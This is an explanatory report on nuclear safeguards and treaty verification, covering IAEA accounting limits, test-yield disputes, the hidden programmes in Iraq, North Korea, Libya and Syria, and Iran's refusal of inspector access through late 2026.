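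Inspectors also use methods that don't depend on weighing plutonium. They study the plant's design and check it during construction, when they can still see the pipes. Cameras record spent fuel before the plant cuts it up, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container of finished plutonium. Between those two stages, thick shielding encloses the process, and the solution is at first so dilute that it would take thousands of litres to hold one significant quantity. But pipes and instrument lines pass through the shielding at more than 1,000 points, and the IAEA admits that it can never completely rule out a hidden design feature.

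The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that judging safeguards by measurement precision alone underestimates them, but that nobody could reliably quantify what cameras and seals add. This is central to the disagreement over large plants, because the critics have a calculation to support their case and the defenders have a plausible argument that they cannot easily quantify. IAEA officials believed that the combined methods were sufficient. John Googin, a consultant at the Oak Ridge nuclear complex, replied that even well-meaning operators of a large plant do not always know where significant amounts of material are.

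Accounting evidence can still expose a false declaration, as it did in North Korea, where plutonium samples contradicted the government's account of its reprocessing.

### The 150-kiloton limit

Measurement error can also make a compliant state look like a violator. The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in July 1974. The treaty banned underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield, or explosive force, above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Neither side had inspectors at the other's test sites, so each had to estimate yields from distant seismic recordings.

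Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from the magnitude of its shock, using a conversion that depends on the rock. American scientists knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, but the hot rock deep beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the colder rock beneath the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. A Soviet explosion therefore produced a stronger signal at distant stations than an American one of the same size. Analysts who applied the Nevada conversion without enough correction overestimated Soviet yields.

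Even without this bias, American officials described the uncertainty as a factor of two. If that range covers 95 percent of estimates, a test of exactly 150 kilotons would appear to exceed the limit half the time, and about one estimate in five would be above 200 kilotons. The two governments had partly anticipated the problem when they agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. But that understanding concerned errors in designing the tests, so it did not help a government whose tests were within the limit but were estimated abroad to exceed it.

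From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. Many seismologists outside the government argued that the yield estimates were consistent with Soviet compliance once corrected for geology. In 1986 American intelligence agencies revised their method, which lowered their estimates of Soviet yields. The scientific case for a pattern of violations was weak, but distant measurements could not prove that every test had stayed below the limit.

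The two governments made progress by reducing the error. In 1988 each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, which gave both sides a better basis for calibration. A new verification protocol, signed in June 1990, allowed each side to measure the other's larger tests with instruments in the ground near the explosion, and to use seismic stations on the other's territory. The treaty entered into force that December, more than 16 years after it was signed.

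### Three inspections or seven

In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on how much uncertainty to accept. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the source of a suspicious signal. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

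Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from seismology. Scientists could estimate how many unexplained signals a year would produce and how likely a given number of visits was to catch a violation. But each government had to decide for itself how much risk of a secret test, or of espionage by the visiting inspectors, was acceptable. A committee of specialists made a similar choice, with less publicity, when it set the IAEA's 5 percent false alarm rate.

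Technical uncertainty also gave opponents of a ban an argument that was hard to answer. A state might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but how much it mattered in practice depended on the geology and on whether anyone could dig such a cavity unnoticed. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, describes how opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a violator and treated any remaining possibility as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters emphasised how hard the deception would be and what a state would risk if it were caught.

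The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about procedures and treaty language as well as the number of inspections. In August 1963 they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the kind that required inspections. The Soviet Union continued testing underground until 1990 and the United States until 1992.

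## Finding what was not declared: Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Syria

Sampling and material balances work only at plants that a state has reported. A state's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the state had to report. Inspectors can test correctness by comparing the declaration with what they find at known sites. But an incomplete declaration may match what they find at every known site, so to test completeness they have to search elsewhere without knowing whether there is anything to find.

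The IAEA has always had a legal duty to look for undeclared nuclear material. Paragraph 2 of the model safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has reported it. The drafters rejected one government's proposal to limit inspections to reported material, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, by the former IAEA lawyer Laura Rockwood. For the next twenty years, however, the agency evaluated each plant separately. Its inspectors looked for undeclared production inside declared plants, especially research reactors, but did not search the rest of the country.

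### Iraq: the buildings next door

Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq checked the fuel of two research reactors at Tuwaitha, a large research centre near Baghdad. During routine inspections, inspectors may enter only the "strategic points" agreed for each plant, so they had no routine right to enter the dozens of other buildings at Tuwaitha. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection, but it had never used that power to look for an undeclared site.

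After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its work on nuclear weapons and sent IAEA inspectors to check. The Council later gave the inspectors powers that no ordinary safeguards agreement provides. They had the right to enter any site in Iraq "at any time and without hindrance" and to stop vehicles, as Kerr (2019) notes in *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States*.

Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, left out its enrichment programme. Inspectors took samples at Tuwaitha that contained traces of enriched uranium Iraq had not reported. An Iraqi engineer who had defected described other sites, and American satellite images showed large pieces of equipment being moved. In late June Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were filming a convoy of lorries carrying the equipment. Iraq then amended its declaration, and the IAEA's Board found Iraq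 non-compliant on 18 July.

Some of the secret work had gone on at Tuwaitha, close to the inspected reactors. Elsewhere, Iraq was building two large enrichment plants and a weapon design centre. In Baghdad that September, inspectors found documents about the weapons work and refused to hand them back. Iraqi officials then held the inspectors in a car park for four days.

Checking one facility at a time had missed Iraq's secret plants because they did not depend on declared fuel. Iraq got much of its uranium from its own ore and from unreported imports, so the accounts at the reactors still balanced. Inspectors had also failed to detect that, inside buildings they visited, Iraq had secretly irradiated small amounts of uranium in a declared reactor and separated a few grams of plutonium.

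Like the inspectors, American planners had missed much of the programme. They had only two nuclear sites on their target list when the air war began, and inspectors later identified more than twenty. Foreign companies had sold Iraq much of the equipment, but no one had put the export records together to look for a pattern.

Within months, the IAEA's member states began to insist on completeness, and in September 1991 they asked the agency to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's inventory. South Africa had built several nuclear devices, dismantled them and joined the NPT that July. It gave inspectors a standing invitation to visit any place connected with the weapons programme. The inspectors compared the past output of its enrichment plants with the uranium it had declared, and in 1993 the IAEA reported that the two were consistent. The case showed that inspectors can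 check completeness rather well when a government wants them to succeed.

### North Korea: the plutonium and the waste did not match

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not conclude its safeguards agreement until 1992. In its initial declaration that May, it reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods at its Yongbyon reactor. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium, the waste and the dust in the equipment.

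Laboratories can estimate when a batch of plutonium was separated by measuring its ratio of americium to plutonium-241. Plutonium from a reactor contains plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then starts to accumulate again. The samples from Yongbyon pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium and the waste also had different mixtures of isotopes, although they should have come from the same fuel. North Korea must have had plutonium it had not declared, but the samples could not show whether it amounted to grams or kilograms.

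The IAEA gave North Korea several chances to explain during the autumn. Meanwhile, the United States supplied satellite images of two sites near Yongbyon that appeared to store nuclear waste. Images from different dates showed that workers had tried to disguise one of them. Waste from the earlier separations could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had produced, so in February 1993 Director General Hans Blix requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear programme.

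Later that month IAEA staff showed the images to the Board in a closed meeting. The Board resolved that access was "essential and urgent", a finding that obliges a state under its safeguards agreement to admit inspectors. North Korea still refused, and on 1 April the Board found it non-compliant.

The Belfer Center does not consider this a failure of safeguards, because inspections had barely begun when the discrepancies appeared. That is fair, though the IAEA needed help from American intelligence to decide where to look next. The United States also needed the IAEA. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that American officials would almost certainly not have been able to visit the plants where the agency took its samples, and satellites could not have dated the plutonium.

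### Swipes, site plans and two-hour notice

At the end of 1993 the IAEA's staff began Programme 93+2, a review of how to find undeclared nuclear work. In 1995 they gave the Board two sets of measures, one the agency could use under existing agreements and another that required new legal authority.

Environmental sampling was in the first set. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. Plants that process these materials shed particles that are very hard to clean up completely. If a plant is declared to enrich uranium only to 4 percent, a highly enriched particle found there needs an explanation.

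A particle found in a swipe sample does not show when it arrived or who brought it. Second-hand equipment can carry contamination from another country, as the IAEA accepted for some of the particles it found in Iran. Inspectors can take swipes only in places they are allowed to enter. Sampling air, soil or water across a region to look for unknown plants requires separate approval from the IAEA Board.

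The second set of measures became the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. It deals directly with the problem at Tuwaitha. A state must describe every building on a nuclear site, and inspectors may go anywhere on that site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also visit closed plants and other declared locations, and may ask to go to places the state has not declared to take environmental samples.

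The protocol still limits where inspectors can go. They may not check the extra information "mechanistically or systematically", so they need a reason for most visits away from sites that hold nuclear material. The state may also arrange a visit so that it protects commercial or military secrets.

### A voluntary protocol

Because the Additional Protocol is voluntary, some governments have concluded that the IAEA may look for undeclared material only in states that have accepted it. Rockwood replies that the duty to verify that a state's declaration is complete comes from the safeguards agreement itself, while the protocol provides better tools. Without the protocol, the IAEA has to rely much more on special inspections. Her reading fits the history better, since the Board had demanded a complete account from North Korea four years before the protocol existed. She is not a neutral observer,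 because she worked on safeguards law at the IAEA for 28 years.

Brazil and Egypt are among the states that have refused to accept the Additional Protocol. They argue that it is voluntary and that the nuclear-weapon states should first keep their own disarmament promises. The Belfer Center calls this misguided, because a country's neighbours want assurance about its nuclear work whatever the nuclear powers do. Suppliers have weakened the pressure to accept the protocol. They made it a condition for exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology but could not agree to do the same for reactors, and Russia agreed to build reactors in Egypt without it.

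South Korea disclosed its laser experiments when it made its first declaration under the additional protocol. This is more persuasive evidence for the protocol than the point supporters often make, that no state has committed a known major breach with one in force. A government that plans to cheat has good reason not to accept a protocol.

The numbers have nearly stopped growing:

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
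|---|---|---|
| States with a comprehensive agreement | 182 | 182 |
| Of these, states that also had the protocol | 137 | 138 |
| States with the broader conclusion that all nuclear material was in peaceful use | 75 | 75 |

The 2024 figures come from the IAEA. The Egyptian news site El Balad reported the 2025 figures from the agency's annual statement. Five nuclear-weapon states and India have protocols adapted to their different agreements. Including these, 144 protocols were in force in June 2025, according to the IAEA.

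A state can wait years for the broader conclusion. South Korea waited three years, and Iraq, which has had an additional protocol since 2012, was still waiting when UNIDIR reviewed its case in 2020.

### Judging the state as a whole

Programme 93+2 also changed how the IAEA interprets its evidence. Analysts now assess whether a country's nuclear activities make sense together, an approach the agency has called the state-level concept since 2005. They might find, for example, that a research institute has published work on a process for which the country has declared no laboratory.

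If the IAEA concludes that a state has no undeclared reprocessing, it can inspect a reactor that uses low-enriched uranium once a year instead of four times, because spent fuel is much less useful to a government that cannot extract the plutonium. The IAEA may therefore inspect identical reactors in two countries at different frequencies.

Governments raised few objections until 2012, when Russia challenged the concept at the IAEA's General Conference. Russia has no comprehensive safeguards agreement and had supported the earlier reforms. Several other states shared some of its concerns. They feared political judgments, wanted to know what counted as "safeguards-relevant information", and asked why the agency's staff could introduce the concept without a vote by member governments. Some complained that the staff were planning inspections "behind closed doors".

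The IAEA replied in an 11-page report in 2013 and a longer one in 2014. It said the concept gave the agency no new legal rights and it would seek the same objectives in every state with a comprehensive agreement. Differences between countries would come from technical factors, such as the plants a state operates and the routes by which it could obtain weapons material. The Belfer Center adds that outside information only helps inspectors decide where to go. If a government passes on a false address, the accused state can clear itself by letting inspectors in.

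The fear of false intelligence was reasonable after what had happened over Iraq. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries, and that its inspectors had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Both findings were correct, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway.

Complaints about subjective judgment are harder to answer because the IAEA keeps most of its evidence confidential, so other governments cannot check how it reached a conclusion about a particular country. The Belfer Center suggests that a small group of trusted experts could audit such decisions. The center also thinks the broader conclusion is worded too strongly. The agency states that all nuclear material "remained in peaceful nuclear activities", when it has established only that it found no indication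 of anything else.

Some critics would let the IAEA investigate signs of undeclared work that came to its attention but not search for them. Rockwood objects that the agency is unlikely to find anything if it doesn't look. This restriction would largely restore the system that failed in Iraq.

### Libya: a programme bought abroad

Libya spent more than a decade trying to acquire an enrichment programme and bought most of what it needed. Its main supplier was the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment work and sold centrifuge technology through middlemen and workshops in several countries. According to Kerr, Libya imported nuclear material, centrifuge components and information about weapon design, but never developed a weapon or the ability to make one.

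The IAEA had a comprehensive safeguards agreement with Libya but did not detect these purchases. A country that buys its equipment needs less research at home, so inspectors have less to find there. The evidence was mostly abroad, in orders, payments and cargo.

British and American intelligence services had been watching the network. Libyan officials began secret talks with the two governments in March 2003. That October a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya was diverted to an Italian port and searched. In December Libya announced that it would give up its programmes for prohibited weapons.

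UNIDIR counts Libya among the states that reported themselves. That is accurate for the IAEA, but Libya first disclosed its activities to governments that already knew a good deal about them. The talks began seven months before the ship was seized, so the seizure cannot have prompted them. Libya also wanted relief from sanctions and better relations with the West, and outsiders can't easily separate these motives.

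Libya then gave inspectors more access than any safeguards document required. It let them see the locations, people and records they asked for well before its Additional Protocol took effect in 2006. The IAEA watched the United States remove the enrichment equipment, and in 2008 the agency declared the outstanding questions resolved.

The case drew attention to trade in sensitive goods. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to control exports of such goods and to outlaw help for non-state groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The IAEA set up a unit that year to study covert nuclear procurement. The agency still depends on companies and governments to report suspicious orders, because an ordinary safeguards agreement does not require states to declare their trade in equipment.

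### Syria: a reactor and a walled-up store

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The IAEA did not receive detailed information until the following April, when the United States released its evidence that the building had been a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. By the time inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site.

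Inspectors nevertheless collected samples that contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria claimed the uranium came from Israeli munitions, which the IAEA thought unlikely. Syria then refused further visits to Dair Alzour and access to other locations the agency considered relevant.

In May 2011 the Director General reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria non-compliant in June by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

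The IAEA never requested a special inspection in Syria. It may have expected Syria to refuse, as North Korea had, and UNIDIR suggests that special inspections had gone unused for so long that requesting one seemed too drastic. But Syria was already refusing voluntary visits, so the agency had little cooperation left to protect. A formal refusal would have given the Board a clear breach to consider, perhaps well before 2011. The request would not necessarily have led inspectors to the hidden uranium, because they would still have needed to know where to look.

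In a letter of 17 July 2026, the government that took power after Bashar al-Assad's fall in December 2024 gave the IAEA the missing location, an undeclared site, and invited inspectors to visit. Director General Rafael Grossi called this a "courageous decision", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Watchdog finds ‘tons’ of nuclear material in Syria*. Grossi said in Antena 3's *Regimul Assad construia în Siria un reactor nuclear configurat să producă arme* that inspectors had to knock down walls and crawl through narrow passages to reach the material.

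They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium. Some 55 tonnes were in fuel rods and the rest was waste, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. One significant quantity of natural uranium is ten tonnes, so the total was more than seven significant quantities. The uranium was not directly usable in a weapon, but a reactor could have turned part of it into plutonium.

Inspectors at Dair Alzour confirmed in August that newly uncovered cooling equipment was consistent with a reactor. Grossi said that the reactor had been complete except for its fuel. He added that its design was very efficient at producing material for weapons, but he would not judge the former government's intentions. news.at's *IAEA stellt 73 Tonnen Uran aus Assad-Ära in Syrien sicher* reports that the IAEA also concluded that Syria had hidden a fuel plant.

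Cameras now monitor the uranium. Syria's foreign minister said in August that he expected the Board to close the non-compliance case in September (Karacaoğlu and Karaahmet, 2026, *Suriye'nin Deyrizor ilinde devrik rejimden kalma "birkaç ton nükleer madde" bulundu*). Grossi left the next steps to the Board and said he had no mandate to investigate North Korea's role.

### Who found what

UNIDIR attributes only three of the eight cases that reached the Board by 2020 to outside information. The Belfer Center discusses only Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria, and argues that intelligence was important in exposing all five. The accounts differ partly because the first clue, the location and the proof often came from different people.

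| Case | First clue to the hidden work | Help in locating it | What inspectors established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Inspections after the war, with outside information | A defector and satellite images | Most of the programme |
| North Korea, 1992–93 | IAEA samples | American satellite images | A false declaration, but not the amount of plutonium |
| Libya, 2003 | British and American intelligence | Libya | The imports and enrichment work |
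| Syria, 2007–11 | Israeli and American intelligence | The same governments | Very likely a reactor |
| Syria, 2026 | The new government | The new government | The uranium, and further evidence of the reactor |

North Korea is the only one of the four countries where inspectors produced the first clear evidence of undeclared activity. They had a new declaration to check and plutonium to sample. Iraq is the only one where a defector is publicly known to have played a large part. Hussein Kamel's defection in 1995, after four years of unusually intrusive inspections, exposed Iraq's plan to use the reactor fuel.

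The IAEA's main contribution was to establish facts that other governments would accept. UNIDIR notes that no member state openly challenged the agency's technical findings in any of the eight cases, even when states disagreed about the response. An accusation from Israel or the United States alone would not have been as widely accepted.

Inspectors came closest to a full account where a government had lost a war, fallen from power or decided to give up its programme. None of these happened in North Korea, and the IAEA has never established how much plutonium the country had separated by 1992.

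## When a state refuses access but stays in the treaty

North Korea refused the special inspection of 1993 and remained a party to the NPT for almost ten more years. Iran has kept inspectors away from its enrichment plants since June 2025 and is still a party. The IAEA cannot force its way into a site and can only report the refusal to governments, which may or may not act.

### From an unanswered question to the Security Council

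Once a refusal of access reaches the Board, Article XII of the IAEA's statute requires the Board to report any breach to the Security Council and call on the state to remedy it "forthwith". The article sets no fixed deadline, but if the state fails to correct the breach "within a reasonable time", as judged by the Board, the Board may impose its own penalties, such as suspending assistance. The IAEA can also suspend the state's membership rights.

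UNIDIR notes that in practice the Board has discretion over whether to report. Paragraph 19 of the model agreement lets the Board report if it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion has occurred. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

Paragraph 19 also sets a low standard of proof. The Board needs to find only that inspectors cannot rule out that a state has taken material. If the Board needed evidence that material had been taken, a state could avoid referral to the Security Council by keeping inspectors away from that evidence.

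The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. A decision needs nine of its fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it unless it is procedural, such as a decision to hold a meeting.

### North Korea's slow exit

North Korea announced on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, about two weeks after the Board had demanded access to the two suspected waste sites. The treaty requires three months' notice. In May the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, but still did not let inspectors into the waste sites.

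In spring 1994 North Korea began to unload the fuel from its Yongbyon reactor and refused to let the IAEA apply its standard checks. Inspectors had wanted to measure fuel rods from known positions in the reactor to work out how long each rod had been there and whether North Korea had secretly replaced some of the fuel in earlier years. Once operators had mixed up the rods, nobody could recover their positions. The IAEA Board concluded in June that North Korea was widening its non-compliance by preventing the agency from verifying the reactor's history.

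In October 1994, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring and stayed in the NPT. In return, the United States promised to arrange two reactors less suited to making plutonium for weapons. North Korea had to return to full compliance with its safeguards agreement only when a significant portion of the reactor project was complete, and the project never got that far. The freeze kept the Yongbyon reactor shut for eight years but postponed the question of how much plutonium North Korea already had.

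In October 2002 the United States confronted North Korea with evidence of a secret enrichment programme, and the following month it and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments under the deal. North Korea told inspectors to leave in December. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT with one day's notice, arguing that it had used up the rest of the notice period in 1993.

The Board replied in February that the safeguards agreement "remains binding and in force" and reported North Korea to the Security Council again. The Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear program in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon, and also demanded that the country retract its withdrawal.

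Inspectors returned in 2007 under an agreement between North Korea and five other governments. They confirmed that the Yongbyon reactor and related plants had shut down, but they had no right to verify nuclear material. North Korea began restricting their work in autumn 2008, and the last inspectors left on 16 April 2009. The IAEA has since monitored the country mainly through satellite images. In November 2026 Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board that North Korea was expanding its Yongbyon enrichment site and had finished the extension's exterior in late October, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani*.

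### Iran's first case took three years

The IAEA first questioned Iran in September 2002, a few weeks after the public disclosure of undeclared nuclear sites. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, visited in February 2003 and reported his concerns to the Board in March. In his written reports that summer, he described a "failure to meet its obligations" and avoided the term "non-compliance". In September 2003 the Board expressed grave concern but also made no formal finding of non-compliance.

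The IAEA Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement on 24 September 2005, after what it called two and a half years of intensive inspections, but even then it put off the report to the Security Council. The Board voted in February 2006 to send the report. In July the Council told Iran to suspend enrichment and, when Iran refused, imposed the first of several rounds of sanctions that December.

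Diplomacy explains much of the delay. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which suspended enrichment for much of that time and let inspectors see more than its safeguards agreement required. An early finding might have ended the suspension and the extra access. Inspectors used the time to learn a good deal about Iran's past imports and experiments, but Iran kept its plants and trained staff, and it resumed enrichment in 2006.

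### Fewer cameras from 2021

In February 2021, in response to American sanctions, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear agreement. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there. But Iran withheld the recordings from cameras in the workshops that made centrifuge parts, and in June 2022 it removed 27 IAEA cameras.

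The IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record from seals, cameras and visits that inspectors use to track declared items. Inspectors can partly repair a gap in the record of stored uranium by measuring what is there and comparing the result with the last verified figure. They have no such check on centrifuges made without monitoring. An unrecorded centrifuge leaves no imbalance in the uranium accounts, and Iran could install it at an undeclared site.

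Inspectors had been asking Iran since 2019 about uranium traces at undeclared locations. IAEA (2025) lists five Board resolutions on Iran between June 2020 and November 2024. On 12 June 2025, with 19 of its 35 members in favour, the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate on these questions was non-compliance, but it did not yet report Iran to the Security Council. The finding concerned old, undeclared work, not the declared stock of highly enriched uranium, which inspectors were still visiting.

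### The strikes and the Cairo agreement

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month because of the danger. On 2 July President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi responded that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

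The two sides tried to work around this disagreement. On 9 September, in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement on procedures for notifications and inspections at all declared sites, including the bombed ones. Less than three weeks later, the UN sanctions suspended under the 2015 agreement came back into force.

By 12 November Iran had taken no steps to implement the Cairo agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. A week later, Grossi told the Board that inspectors were back in the country and had visited many undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). Both accounts can be true, because inspectors had resumed some ordinary work but had not reached the bombed sites or the highly enriched uranium.

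On 20 November the Board asked Grossi to report every quarter on the location, amount and chemical form of Iran's uranium. Iran terminated the Cairo agreement by letter the same day. Araghchi said the return of the UN sanctions had already removed the agreement's basis, according to a news report reposted on the blog Awesome Capital (2025).

### The second war and the second referral

Tabnak, an Iranian news site, has published a condensed version of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which includes the correspondence. In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that without information and access it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. Iran replied on 2 February that continuing threats made normal safeguards legally untenable and practically impossible. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored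 uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. Iran refused the inspectors' request to check.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, starting a war that had not formally ended by late November. The heaviest fighting subsided in April. On 10 June the Board repeated its finding of non-compliance and widened the complaint to include the declared uranium. It also invoked Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which corresponds to paragraph 19 of the model agreement.

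On 17 June, Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum that left the future of Iran's enriched uranium to a final agreement. One option was to dilute it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger voting against. Iran's allies on the Council made further action unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The day after the vote, Russia and China also opposed an attempt to revive the UN committee that oversees sanctions on Iran (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026).

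Russia and China could not veto the Security Council's meeting on 27 October because the vote to hold it was procedural, according to the Iranian newspaper Kayhan. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, A News reported. China's ambassador argued that the Council's mandate to consider Iran's nuclear programme had expired in October 2025, according to the Iranian news agency ABNA. The Council heard from Grossi and took no new measures.

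### "Cannot verify" and "has diverted"

In the report of 13 November, Grossi wrote that the IAEA "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, according to The Business Times. This describes what inspectors do not know, though readers can easily take it for an accusation. The statement is consistent with Iran's uranium being under rubble, still in the tunnels, or in a safer store that Iran has not disclosed. It is also consistent with Iran having taken some of the uranium for a weapon.

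His statement also does not support Iran's claim that its programme is peaceful. Before June 2025, inspectors could confirm the amount in storage. In an earlier report, from June 2026, the IAEA said it could not provide any information on the stock's "current size, composition or whereabouts", according to All Israel News. Hürriyet Daily News quoted the agency in November as calling this lack of information "a matter of serious proliferation concern".

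Even with full access, inspectors might not be able to account for all of Iran's enriched uranium now. At 60 percent enrichment, one significant quantity is about 42 kilograms of uranium, or less than a tenth of the stock last recorded. If inspectors returned and found 90 percent of the material, they would have to work out whether the bombing had destroyed or buried the rest or someone had removed it. They would have no unbroken record from seals and cameras to narrow down when and where the uranium went missing, so they would depend on debris, interviews and Iran's own account.

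### Iran's reasons for refusing

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argues that blaming his government reverses cause and effect and treats the victim as the aggressor, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Inspectors visited Iran's enrichment plants almost daily before the June 2025 strikes. In a joint statement in November 2026, Iran, China and Russia said attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "materially impracticable". They called for an end to the attacks and all threats, and for credible assurances that neither would recur, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*.

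Iran also fears that the United States and Israel would use inspectors' information to choose targets. It has accused Grossi of passing them sensitive details, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. No public proof supports the accusation, but the fear is not absurd. Both rounds of attacks came soon after critical IAEA findings, and an accurate report of where the uranium is now would also show an attacker where to bomb. In the 1990s American intelligence used the UN commission that inspected Iraq's non-nuclear weapons programmes to eavesdrop. In November 2026 the US State Department offered a 20 million dollar reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran said could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

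The IAEA argues that none of this cancels Iran's obligations. A party that believes extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests may leave the NPT on three months' notice, but it has no right to stay in the treaty and suspend inspections. The IAEA has acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and Grossi has offered to discuss Iran's legitimate safety and security concerns. He told the Security Council that a revised Cairo agreement could help with the practical problems at the bombed sites.

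Iran's case for refusing access is strongest at the bombed sites, which may contain unexploded bombs and unstable tunnels, and where a visit could expose what survived. The case is much weaker at undamaged sites. Grossi told the Council that Iran had also withheld information about, and access to, facilities that had not been attacked, except the Bushehr power station. Iran presents its approval of every scheduled inspection at Bushehr in 2026 as evidence of good faith. But Bushehr runs on low-enriched fuel from Russia, and inspections there cannot show what happened to the uranium enriched to 60 percent.

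It is also unclear when the conditions for letting inspectors back would be met. No one can certify that all threats against Iran have disappeared, so Iran could postpone inspections for years while claiming to be willing to accept them. On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, added that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Grossi has said that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter and the IAEA's statute, but Iran wants the agency to condemn these particular attacks.

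### What a state can gain by waiting

The Board has moved at very different speeds.

| Case | Time from first report or resolution to a finding | Time from the finding to a report to the Security Council | Council's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | Under 2 months | None | A resolution within weeks; nuclear sanctions after 13 years |
| Iran, from 2003 | 30 months | Over 4 months | A resolution after 5 months; sanctions that year |
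| Syria, from 2008 | 36 months | None | No action |
| Iran, from 2020 | 60 months | 15 months | One meeting by the end of November 2026 |

The rules contain no deadline that would have prevented these delays. Inspectors aim to check highly enriched uranium every month, but the Board has no comparable time limit for acting once a state refuses the check. Each new letter, visit or partial concession also gives governments a reason to wait for the next meeting. Iran made all of its uranium enriched to 60 percent between the Board's resolution of June 2020 and its finding of June 2025. Although Iran did so openly and the Board was asking about something else, the example shows how much a programme can grow while an investigation is pending.

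Delay also weakens the evidence. After North Korea had been unloading fuel rods for a few weeks, inspectors could no longer use them to reconstruct the reactor's history. Syria had cleared the ruins at Dair Alzour by the time inspectors arrived. A state that removes evidence may be accused of obstruction, but that accusation is often easier to defend against than what the evidence might have shown.

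Delay can also hurt the state, however. Iran endured years of sanctions, and the lack of a timely answer from inspectors did not protect it from attack. That uncertainty may have made an attack more likely, since governments that cannot rule out a weapon may assume the worst. A state gains most from delay if it needs only a little more time and expects no one to use force in the meantime, as was largely true of North Korea after 2003.

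### Would automatic penalties drive states out?

One possible remedy is to agree in advance on sanctions that take effect, without another vote, once a state has refused access for a set number of days. Critics object that such a state would leave the NPT, and inspectors would then have no rights there.

North Korea's behaviour gives some support to the objection that penalties drive states out of the treaty. It expelled inspectors in 2002, soon after losing its fuel shipments. But it had first announced its withdrawal in 1993 in response to a demand for inspection, before anyone had penalised it. Avoiding penalties will not prevent a state from leaving if a demand for access is enough to make it leave.

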